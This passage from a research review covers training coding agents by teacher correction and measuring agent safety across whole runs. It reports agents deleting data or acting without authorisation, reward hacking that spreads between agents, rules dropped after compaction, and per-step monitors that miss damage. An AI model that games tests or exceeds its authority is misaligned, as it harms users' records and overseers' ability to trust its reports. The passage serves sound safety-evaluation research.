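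Li and colleagues also tested a version in which the student starts and the teacher finishes, as in the mid-run corrections, but the teacher also labels the student's turns. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks each student solved. It covers 466 of the 500 tasks because the other 34 would not run in the researchers' set-up.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
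| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Control alternates by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Alternating control beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for the 4B student and 3.6 for the 8B student, or 17 to 18 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so either lead could be partly luck. But the method also came first on 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks, where the students solved 17 and 19, compared with 16 each after distillation.

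The other comparisons are less even. Reinforcement learning used only 293 tasks, so its poor result is weak evidence of how it would perform with more. Fine-tuning used 684 runs, while the alternating method could use up to 2,560. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the methods with equal numbers of training samples, using the 4B student and 100 of the SWE-bench tasks. Fine-tuning peaked at 20% then fell to 19%, while the alternating method reached 26%, so the amount of data does not explain the whole difference.

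The alternating method also learned faster at first. After about 3,000 samples, it had reached 20% on those 100 tasks, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation. A weak student acting alone often gets stuck early, so the teacher ends up grading runs that are unlikely to succeed. When the teacher takes some of the turns, more runs reach the later stages of a task. The planner's help had a similar benefit in the Mario game.

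### Divergence in the student's own situations

Li and colleagues also measured a quantity close to the error rate that DAgger's guarantee depends on. At several stages of training, they had the 4B student attempt 100 SWE-Gym tasks by itself and calculated its reverse KL divergence from the teacher over everything it wrote.

With fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126. With alternating control, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. At a divergence of 0.10, the student gives its own tokens about 11% more probability than the teacher does, on a geometric average, compared with 13% at 0.126 and 31% at 0.27.

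Li and colleagues attribute the rise in divergence to distribution shift, because the teacher's runs don't cover the situations that the fine-tuned student reaches. Overfitting to only 684 runs could have the same effect. Measuring the divergence on new teacher runs would help separate the two explanations, because overfitting would raise it there too, while distribution shift would raise it mainly in the student's own runs.

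Like any average, the measure can hide a rare but serious error, such as a wrong file path in a delete command. The divergence can also be low when the student and teacher make the same mistake.

### Which failures remained

Li and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, choose the main cause of each failure. Here are the results for the 4B student, as shares of all 466 runs.

| Outcome | Fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | Alternating control |
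|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 22.9% | 23.4% | 27.3% |
| Wrong solution | 41.7% | 47.5% | 45.5% |
| Change to the wrong file | 17.8% | 14.3% | 13.9% |
| Syntax or runtime error | 15.2% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| No patch submitted | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% |

Before training, the student failed to submit a patch in 47.9% of runs, and all three methods nearly eliminated these failures. Compared with fine-tuning, alternating control reduced wrong-file failures and code errors by about four percentage points each. Slightly more than half of that reduction showed up as solved tasks, and the rest as wrong solutions in the right place. The categories were assigned automatically and are approximate. Lauffer and colleagues, who used a similar procedure, cite 87% agreement with human judgements.

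Li and colleagues classify more than half of the runs that still ended without a patch as cases where the history grew longer than the model could read. They conclude that context length is the main remaining bottleneck, but the evidence is thin because only about ten runs ended without a patch.

### Other tasks, larger students and weaker teachers

The two programming studies don't show whether correction works as well on other tasks. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests it on question answering with a search tool, text-based household tasks, and command-line work. The teacher takes over from the student for only a few turns, and the student trains on those turns whether or not the run succeeds. On the search and command-line tasks, this beat the best result from cloning and reduced the estimated cost of running the teacher by 20% and 83%, respectively.

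Two or three teacher turns were enough on the search tasks, and five worked better than one on the household tasks. A single corrected action may be too little to show an agent how to recover from a mistake. Reinforcement learning cost four to six times as much to reach the same accuracy on the search tasks.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes a variant for agents that use websites, in which the teacher rewrites the steps of failed runs. Fifteen failed runs yielded 363 usable corrections because one run can contain many steps worth changing.

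Most of these studies train small student models. The best students in the alternating-control study solved fewer than a third of their tasks and were far weaker than the agents in METR's latest tests. Developers also use distillation to train larger models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), for example, describes distilling teachers specialised in programming, search, office work and other tasks into one large model. But that doesn't show how much DAgger-style correction would add to an agent that already recovers well from its mistakes on its own.

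A teacher's mistakes limit what the student can learn. The teacher, Qwen3-Coder, solved only 684 of the 2,338 training tasks (29%) when it worked alone. In the alternating runs, it still supplied labels for tasks it could not solve. A run could become training data if it produced a valid patch, even if the patch was incorrect. The students improved anyway, probably because the teacher's advice on searching, editing and testing was useful even when its final solution was wrong.

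### Correcting unsafe actions

Neither programming study measured safety, so an agent that deleted an unrelated file while producing a working patch would count as successful in both.

Training for better task performance does not necessarily undo earlier safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tool-using agents kept 84% of their safety gains after being trained to be more helpful. But the helpfulness training used preferences between responses, not corrections to the agents' own runs.

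Published work on correcting unsafe actions in agents' own runs is scarce. Most related studies concern what a model writes, not what it does with tools. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a copy of the model with extra safety guidance to correct the model's own answers to harmful requests, token by token. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compares the two kinds of distillation on a 1.7B model and finds that training on a safe teacher's text can work worse than ordinary safety training. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning and notes that earlier research had largely neglected which unsafe states to train on.

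Two methods for training agents come closer to DAgger. *RUBAS* (2026) uses reinforcement learning and scores whole runs for safety and helpfulness, but no teacher shows the agent a better action. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* pairs histories from an agent's own runs with safe next actions, similar to DAgger's labelling. It applies this to malicious requests split over several turns, and labels only the response to the last request, not every step of the run.

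Training on the student's own runs may be unnecessary when the developer already knows what triggers the unsafe behaviour. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that decide whether to carry out requests on items such as files. After correctly deleting a file whose legal hold had been lifted, an agent became more likely to delete a file still under hold. The researchers put both kinds of item into every training run and had students imitate a teacher that rarely made this mistake. For three students tested together, the share of safe runs after such a precedent rose from 73–82% to 100%.

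This was behavioral cloning, since the teacher produced the runs. Like Pomerleau's shifted camera images, it worked because the researchers could construct the difficult situation in advance. When Tian and colleagues used a teacher that often made the mistake itself, the students were safe in only 37–39% of runs, less often than before training.

A teacher model can also pass on an unsafe habit through runs that look harmless. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to prefer deletion, then had it carry out safe tasks. They discarded every run that contained a word or tool associated with deletion and trained student models on the rest. In later tests with working tools, 33.9% of runs by one group of these students ended with the permanent loss of a file, account or other resource. The figure was 6.4% for the original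 model and 11.2% for students of a teacher trained in the same way to prefer reversible actions.

The students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete anything. In a related test, the size of the effect varied greatly between training runs. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the preference. A second filter, which used a language model to look for any hint of deletion, did not stop it. They recommend testing how both teacher and student behave on ambiguous tasks, because inspecting the training data is not enough. The students learned from the teacher's runs, so it is unknown whether labels on a student's own runs would transfer such a habit more or less strongly.

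## 2025–2026: Unsafe runs made of acceptable actions

An agent can finish its task and still cause damage along the way, which *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls "harmful success". A user who sees the finished work has little reason to look for the damage. The harm sometimes comes from one action that is clearly at fault, but it can also come from a combination of actions that would each pass a reasonable check.

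### How three reasonable steps can lose files

Suppose a user asks the filing assistant to free some space on the main drive without losing any records. The assistant takes three steps.

1. It copies the invoices from 2019 to 2021 onto a cheaper archive drive. Copying destroys nothing.
2. The archive drive is nearly full of old system logs, so the assistant sets it to delete files more than a year old every night. This is routine housekeeping, and the invoices are still on the main drive.
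3. It confirms that the archive drive holds an identical copy of every invoice, then deletes the originals, as a careful person would.

That night, the archive drive deletes the copies, because the invoices are more than a year old.

Someone who saw only the delete command and the current file listings would approve the third step. To see the danger, they would also need to know that the assistant had changed the retention setting, that the copies had kept their original dates, and that no other backup existed.

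In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) list five things to check about an agent's action: whether the user authorised it, whether the system supports it, whether the agent has evidence for its factual claims, whether it made the necessary checks first, and whether it has kept track of the current state. The deletion fails only the last of these, because the assistant has lost track of the rule it set one step earlier. *BraveGuard* (2026) labels whole runs because an action's safety may depend on files the agent read earlier, later network activity or the state of the system.

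### Solved tasks with damage along the way

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run much like this example. An agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved.

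They studied 2,518 runs: 1,851 on tasks in a computer terminal, 565 on software repairs and 102 on biological data analysis. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. For the terminal and software runs, the team also had a label for every step. A step counted as a mistake only if it changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task.

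The mistakes were heavily clustered. In the terminal runs, 10.9% of steps were mistakes. If mistakes were independent, about 3% of runs of average length (31 steps) would have none, but 55% of the runs had none. A step was wrong 58% of the time after a mistake and 5% of the time after a correct step. Some of this difference is probably because agents make more mistakes on hard tasks.

Step labels were also a poor guide to whether a run succeeded. In 588 runs, or 43% of all failures, the agent failed even though the annotators had found no mistaken step. A series of weak decisions can cause a task to fail even if none is bad enough to count as a mistake. In another 343 runs, the agent solved the task despite a mistake.

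Recovery depended on the type of task. Of the 259 software runs that contained a mistake, 72% still solved the task, although the agents' written reasoning overlooked the mistake in 76%. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task in only 19% of the runs that contained one. Rahman and colleagues attribute the higher recovery rate in software to the projects' tests, which expose an error and confirm the fix. This is plausible, but the two kinds of task differ in other ways, and they present the comparison as tentative.

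Such tests usually check only whether the code works, so the team also did a separate safety audit using a keyword search and a language model judge that read whole runs. The audit found 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. The task required none of them, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk.

The annotators had labelled 54% of these unsafe actions as correct steps. Their labels measured progress on the task, and clearing a directory frees space the task needs. A per-action score based on those labels would count these unsafe actions as successes.

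Serious harm was rare in these runs. Between 3 and 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two language models judged them. Agents exceed their authority more often than that in tests designed to tempt them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents did something the user had not authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, at similar rates whether or not the action did direct harm.

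### How well models judge single steps

People cannot read every long run, so developers often use language models as judges. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in this role. They collected 1,000 runs by five agents, with 8,509 steps in total. Two human experts separately labelled the steps in each run as correct, neutral or incorrect, and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Once an agent made an error, later steps that depended on it also counted as incorrect until the agent corrected the error.

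The best judge, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, matched 81.6% of the step labels but correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8% of runs. On a question-answering test where runs averaged three to five steps, its step accuracy was 75.8% and its first-error accuracy was 70.4%. On customer-service conversations of about 13 to 16 steps, its step accuracy rose to 83.4% but its first-error accuracy fell to 63.6%. The two tests differ in more than length, but they show that a judge can label more steps correctly and still be worse at finding a run's first error.

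Rahman and colleagues found even lower accuracy on their longer runs. They had six leading models judge a mix of failed and correct runs. The best judge picked the exact step of the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. Accepting answers within three steps of the mistake raised the best results to about half. A small model they trained on their own step labels located mistakes better than the much larger judges.

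An agent can also improve its step score by giving up. In Fan and colleagues' data, the smallest agent, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It often stopped early on difficult tasks, before it could make more errors.

### Safety labels for steps and for runs

Wang and colleagues' benchmark has safety labels for both steps and whole runs. It contains 596 runs, averaging 24 steps, in which nobody attacks the agent or asks for anything harmful. The researchers created most of the unsafe runs by taking a safe run and inserting one to three mistakes. The table gives scores out of 100 that penalise both missed risks and false alarms.

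| Judgement | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Is the complete run unsafe? | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Which steps are risky, to within three steps? | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Which steps are risky, and what exact type of failure is each? | 36.1 | 73.2 |

Judging a run in progress was also difficult. Wang and colleagues cut off unsafe runs just after the first risky action and mixed them with the beginnings of safe runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 67% of these partial runs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge that does well on finished runs may therefore be much less useful while there is still time to stop the agent.

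These figures measure the judges' accuracy, not how often step labels and run labels disagree. In this benchmark, every unsafe run contains a labelled risky step by design. *AgentDoG* (2026) likewise defines a run as unsafe if any unsafe behaviour is visible at any point, and *ATBench* (2026) labels only whole runs. Measuring that disagreement would require one group to judge each action without its history and another to judge the complete runs. The closest figure is the 54% from the safety audit, which compares labels for task progress with judgements about safety.

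It can be hard to decide which step to label unsafe. *DreamGuard* (2026) chooses the earliest action that crosses a safety boundary by itself, and excludes a run from its timing tests if the record shows no such action. In the invoice example, that action is the deletion. *StepSafe* (2026) also marks the first warning sign, from which point a monitor should ask the user before letting the agent continue. For the invoices, this could be the new retention setting. Asking about it would interrupt a harmless action, but might remind the user that the drive now holds invoices.

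### Drifting away from the goal

In *goal drift*, an agent gradually moves away from the goal it received. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift is hard to detect during a run because it builds up from actions that each look plausible.

Arike and colleagues showed in 2025 that agents could drift from their goal over long runs when pressured to pursue a competing one. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer agents in a stock-trading simulation where their goal was to maximise a hedge fund's profits. The agents mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not correct course, much as models made more errors when their history contained planted errors.

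*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested whether coding agents kept following a constraint from their initial instructions. It identifies three likely causes of drift: conflict between the constraint and the model's own values, pressure to break the constraint, and accumulated context. If accumulated context matters in practice, short tests will underestimate drift.

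### Instructions lost from a long history

An agent can also lose an instruction altogether. When a run becomes too long for the model to read, the harness usually has the model summarise it, then continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. The agent can reread its files afterwards, but a rule that the user gave only in conversation is lost if the summary leaves it out.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how many rules summaries leave out, using programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and by the tenth almost two were missing, even though the harness prompted for a summary that kept the user's constraints. The average varied widely by model, with GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51.

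They also examined 44 real programming sessions, using language models to extract the users' instructions and check which ones the summaries kept. The summaries lost 6% of instructions about what to build, but 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps the information it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include what to leave alone. For the two models with the longest context windows that compacted regularly, the timing of the summaries had no measurable effect on task scores, so an ordinary performance test could miss the lost rules.

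An agent that loses a rule does not necessarily break it. In these runs, cheating began before the first summary, so lost rules could not explain why it started. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the effect of lost rules more directly. In one of its nine scenarios, an agent has a rule against emailing anyone outside the company, works through a long series of other tasks, and is then asked to send a contract to an outside lawyer.

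None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in view, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of trials. Across 81 compacted histories, the violation rate was zero in the 18 that still contained the rule and 40% in the other 63. Chen also edited a summary by hand for one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary left it out, and in none when Chen restored it.

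The quality of the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, though each figure comes from only 15 trials. The summaries were deliberately very short, and each scenario ended with a request to do something the rules forbade, so violations should be less common in everyday use. Copying the rules back into the context after every compaction eliminated the violations in these tests.

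A guard that reads the same summary as the agent wouldn't see the rule either. Sending a contract to a lawyer looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the company forbids it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, where each one's situation depends partly on what the others have done. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how this affects cheating. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

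When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Which agents saw a cheat depended on what their teammates did, but experiments in which Vaid controlled the record gave similar results. With one accepted cheat in the record, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view.

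Approval was part of the reason agents cheated. Among agents with no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. But the record also showed agents how to pass the tests, which honest code could not do. This may explain why rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer judging one submission at a time rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who saw the cheats there cheated anyway.

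Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' work. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after first exposure to the cheat, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, however, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their first problem had an empty record.

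Every task in these experiments was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the rates may not apply to other work. Each cheat can be detected from a single submission, but testing an agent alone would have produced only the 7% figure, without showing that the rate could exceed 90% in a team.

### When checking single actions is enough

Some harms are obvious from a single action, such as deleting a company's live database or sending a customer's social security number to a stranger. A check before the action can prevent these harms, but judging the run after it finishes is too late if the damage can't be undone.

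*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* tested agents with "skills", reusable instructions for carrying out tasks. The skills improved performance on ordinary tasks but also made agents more likely to take unsafe actions when a request was harmful. Checking each action before execution reduced these unsafe actions and kept the gains on ordinary tasks.

A per-action check can also prevent harm from a combination of actions if it examines the state that each action would produce. *ToolGate* (2026) sets out the logic for agents that use tools. If a safety condition holds at the start of a run, and the system allows only actions that preserve it, it holds after every step. For the invoices, the condition could be that every record exists in at least one place where no rule will delete it. The copying and the new retention setting preserve this condition because the originals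 remain on the main drive. Deleting the originals would break it, so the check would block the third step.

This method requires someone to think of the right condition in advance, and the checker needs accurate information about everything that condition covers. For the invoices, that means the retention settings on both drives and the date of every file. A check that reads only the delete command would still approve it.

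## How to evaluate an agent's safety over whole runs

Suppose the developer of the filing assistant wants to know, before releasing it, how often it will damage a user's records. The most direct test is to give it complete tasks in copies of realistic file stores, where its commands take effect but can't destroy anything of value. The tester records whether each run contains a violation and at which step the first one occurs. The tester also starts some runs from stores that the assistant has already muddled, to see whether it notices and repairs its mistakes.

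### Counting violations by run

The tester must decide in advance what counts as a violation, such as deleting the last copy of a file or sharing a folder without permission. The main result is the run-level violation rate. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) uses this measure and also counts how often a safety check blocked an action in each run.

Evaluators should count blocked attempts separately, because the safeguard that stopped them in the test may be missing or weaker in real use. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of one group of cases but completed them in 41%, though the two figures come from different test environments.

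A program can detect many violations by comparing the file store before and after each command. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* uses fixed checks like this where possible, and a language model judge when a violation depends on the meaning of a request or an action. The judge doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning or the run's experimental condition.

That study's violation rate excludes runs that the judge can't resolve, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose 300 runs include 6 clear violations and 20 unresolved cases. Leaving out the unresolved runs gives a rate of 2.1%, but the true share could be from 2.0% to 8.7%, so it is better to publish that range.

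Evaluators should also report the severity of violations alongside their rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give each violating run a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its worst violation. They multiply the violation rate by the average weight and subtract the result from 1 to get a safety score. An agent that does serious harm in 1% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that does minor harm in 4%, so the rate and average weight reported separately are more informative than the score. The authors also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare catastrophes.

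### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the assistant completes 300 independent runs without a violation. Its true violation rate could still be above zero. To find an upper bound, the tester looks for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.99%.

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 1% per run. For other numbers of clean runs, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. A single violation in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

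Small tests establish very little by this measure. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) reports a pass rate of 58.9% on 34 test cases, which is enough to reveal serious problems in that agent. Even if the agent had passed all 34, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been 8.4%. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that requires a dangerous failure probability below one in 100,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

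The runs must also be independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks make 300 runs, but if the task alone determines whether the agent commits a violation, they provide only as much information as 30 runs, and the upper bound rises to 9.5%. Repeated attempts do tend to have the same result. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under independence. A tester with a fixed budget who wants an overall violation rate should therefore usually add tasks before adding attempts. The bound also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test.

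It is tempting to count steps instead. If each of the 300 runs has 100 steps, the test contains 30,000 clean steps, and treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 0.01% per step. But steps in the same run share a task, a file store and a history. The *within-run correlation* measures how similar their results are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if all the steps in a run have the same result. With a correlation of 0.2, the number of independent steps that would carry the same information is

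30,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 30,000 / 20.8 ≈ 1,440.

| Within-run correlation | Equivalent independent steps | Approximate upper bound per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 1,440 | 0.21% |
| 0.5 | 594 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 300 | 1% |

For the second filing assistant, which gets half its actions wrong in 2% of its runs, the correlation between actions in the same run is about 0.5. But a tester can't estimate this correlation from a test with no violations. The tester can calculate the bound per run without it, which is a good reason to use runs as the unit.

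### When the first violation happens

A tester who records the step of each run's first violation can estimate the hazard rate. The hazard rate for a stretch of the run is the number of runs whose first violation occurs in that stretch, divided by the number that reached it without a violation. The invented example below has 1,000 runs of different lengths, and runs finish only at the end of a stretch.

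| Steps | Clean runs at the start | First violations | Runs that finish cleanly | Hazard for the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 1,000 | 5 | 395 | 0.5% |
| 51–100 | 600 | 6 | 294 | 1% |
| 101–150 | 300 | 9 | 291 | 3% |

The number of violations rises only from 5 to 9, but the hazard rises sixfold because fewer runs reach the later steps. Overall, 2% of runs contain a violation. For a task that needs all 150 steps, the estimated chance of a violation is 1 − (0.995 × 0.99 × 0.97), or about 4.5%. A developer who published only the 2% figure would mislead users with long tasks.

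*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to the step at which an agent chooses to end an episode. It also fits a regression with a separate term for each step to estimate how much a change of model or conditions raises the hazard. Runs that reach the 20-step limit count as *censored*, meaning the agent had not ended the episode when observation stopped.

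Censoring can bias the hazard estimate if runs stop for reasons related to safety. If an agent gives up on difficult tasks, only its easier runs reach the later stretches, so the estimated hazard there will be too low. The tester should record why each run ended.

Short runs can't settle the risk of long ones unless we know how the hazard changes over a run. If the hazard is constant, the 1% upper bound from 300 clean runs of 100 steps becomes about 9.5% for runs of 1,000 steps. If it rises, the same test gives no upper bound on the risk after step 100. The models in Chen's compaction tests broke rules only after a summary had replaced the original conversation, so a test that ends before the first summary would miss this failure.

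Running tasks of different lengths is of limited help, because longer tasks may also be harder in other ways. Zhao proves that the usual curve of success against task length, however precisely measured, can't rule out a risk of failure that rises during each task. Under some assumptions, repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information.

Suppose the risk of failure adds up over a task. Succeeding at the task twice is then as hard as succeeding once at a task with double the total risk. If the hazard, or risk per minute, is constant, that riskier task is twice as long. If the hazard rises during the task, the riskier task is less than twice as long, because later minutes add more risk.

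Zhao applied this to METR's task results. In the older of two datasets, estimates for all five leading models suggested a rising hazard when the pairs of attempts came from different batches of runs. In the newer dataset, estimates for three of five did. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, the results were unclear for all ten leading models in the newer dataset. No model in either dataset showed clear evidence of a falling hazard.

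These results are about task failure, and they depend on treating a long task as a short one that continues. METR's data can't be used to test that assumption, because no task appears at more than one length. A tester can collect the missing data by giving the filing assistant the same job with 50, 200 and 800 documents, several times each.

### Errors after errors

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show why recovery needs its own measurement. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing the error at each contaminated step, about 60% survive. Both agents would have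 the same 3% error rate in a test on clean recorded situations.

A tester can estimate such numbers for a real agent by comparing its error rate after a correct step with its error rate after a mistake. Wang and colleagues cite results for GPT-4 in a programming harness, where 90.5% of attempted edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. The drop does not prove that one failure caused the next, since hard tasks make both failures more likely.

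Evaluators can deal with this problem by planting the error themselves, as Sinha and colleagues did in their running-total experiment. *StateWise* (2026) tests an agent with long-term memory by changing one stored record and keeping the task, the other records and the safety rules the same. Deleting the false record reduced harm but left the agent without information it needed for the task.

### Starting from damaged states

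A damaged-state test measures recovery by starting the agent in the middle of a run that has already gone wrong. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such test for desktop agents, with 2,250 starting points taken from 619 failed runs by six agents. Hu and colleagues traced each failure to its original mistake, repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, and restored the computer to its state 0 to 25 steps after the original mistake. The agent received the task and the history of its own failed run, with no warning that anything was wrong, and could take up to 100 more steps.

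At every starting depth, the agents noticed the problem in at most 44.0% of cases. GPT 5.5 had the highest rate of completing the task in at least one of three attempts, at 25.5%. Noticing the error made little difference, as agents succeeded in 15.6% of the runs where they noticed it and 12.2% of those where they did not. Agents often identified a problem and then left the affected files unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an agent restores the wrong state and carries on as if the repair had worked.

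A high completion rate from a clean start did not guarantee that an agent would notice errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of ordinary tasks but noticed only 7.8–18.5% of its own inherited errors, while OpenCUA-72B solved 5.1% and noticed 14.1–26.1%. The agents did not face the same errors, so we can't use these figures to rank their ability to notice mistakes.

These recovery rates should not go directly into the contamination model above, because every starting point comes from a run that failed, so the test leaves out the mistakes that agents fixed by themselves. The filing assistant's tester could avoid this by sampling damaged stores from all runs, including successful ones. For safety, the share of restarts that do further damage matters more than whether one attempt in three succeeds.

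Planted errors are easier to produce in large numbers, but they may differ from the errors agents make on their own. Errors in planning and perception caused 57.3% of the failures that Hu and colleagues studied, and the median error took 17 steps to become evident. In two earlier collections, most errors were slips in carrying out an action, such as clicking the wrong place. *ParaRecover* (2026) combines real errors with planted ones, including several that spread over multiple rounds.

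### Finding out what a takeover prevented

On the road, nobody can see what a car would have done without a takeover, but a tester can often find out for a software agent by copying the whole environment at that moment. The human continues in one copy and the agent in the other. Repeating both continuations several times gives an estimate of the benefit:

violation rate if the agent continues − violation rate if the human takes over.

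*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses paired continuations to test an automatic recovery step that shows the agent an up-to-date view of its surroundings. The paper counts *rescues*, where the step turns a failure into a success, separately from *harms*, where it turns a success into a failure. The average effect is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, so a gain of three percentage points could mean three rescues and no harms in every 100 runs, or 20 rescues and 17 harms. A developer would probably want to use the first intervention everywhere, but the second only where it is likely to help.

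An agent may also succeed on a second try by chance. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this in a simulated retail back office. They restore a failed run to an earlier step, replace one action, and let the original agent finish five times. They then restore the same step, repeat the agent's own action, and subtract the resulting success rate from the rate with the replacement. After this correction, replacements chosen by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures, although the differences between models were not statistically reliable.

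Canale and Soulis also tested models as live supervisors. The supervisor saw each irreversible action before it took effect and could replace one action per run, without knowing how the run would end. They included runs that would have succeeded without intervention, so unnecessary interventions lowered the supervisor's score. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished failures but came last of the five live supervisors. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower when intervening live than when diagnosing failures afterward. Testing on completed runs is therefore not enough to choose a monitor.

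Copies of a run are useful only if they behave like the original. Canale and Soulis check that every replayed observation matches the recording exactly before they change anything. That may not be possible outside a test environment, where an agent may have sent an email or used a service that nobody can restore. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) lets testers branch from a recorded conversation with alternatives such as asking for approval, and labels each branch as executed, validated or estimated. The labels help because an estimated outcome is much weaker evidence than an executed one.

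### Alarms and misses over a whole run

A classifier that checks every action needs a much lower false-alarm rate than its per-action score might suggest. If it flags 0.5% of harmless actions and the alarms are independent, the share of harmless 200-step runs with at least one alarm is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%.

To wrongly flag only 5% of safe 200-action runs, a monitor that scores each action could raise only about one false alarm in 3,900 actions, assuming false alarms are independent. If they cluster in a few runs, fewer runs are flagged, so the tester has to count flagged runs directly.

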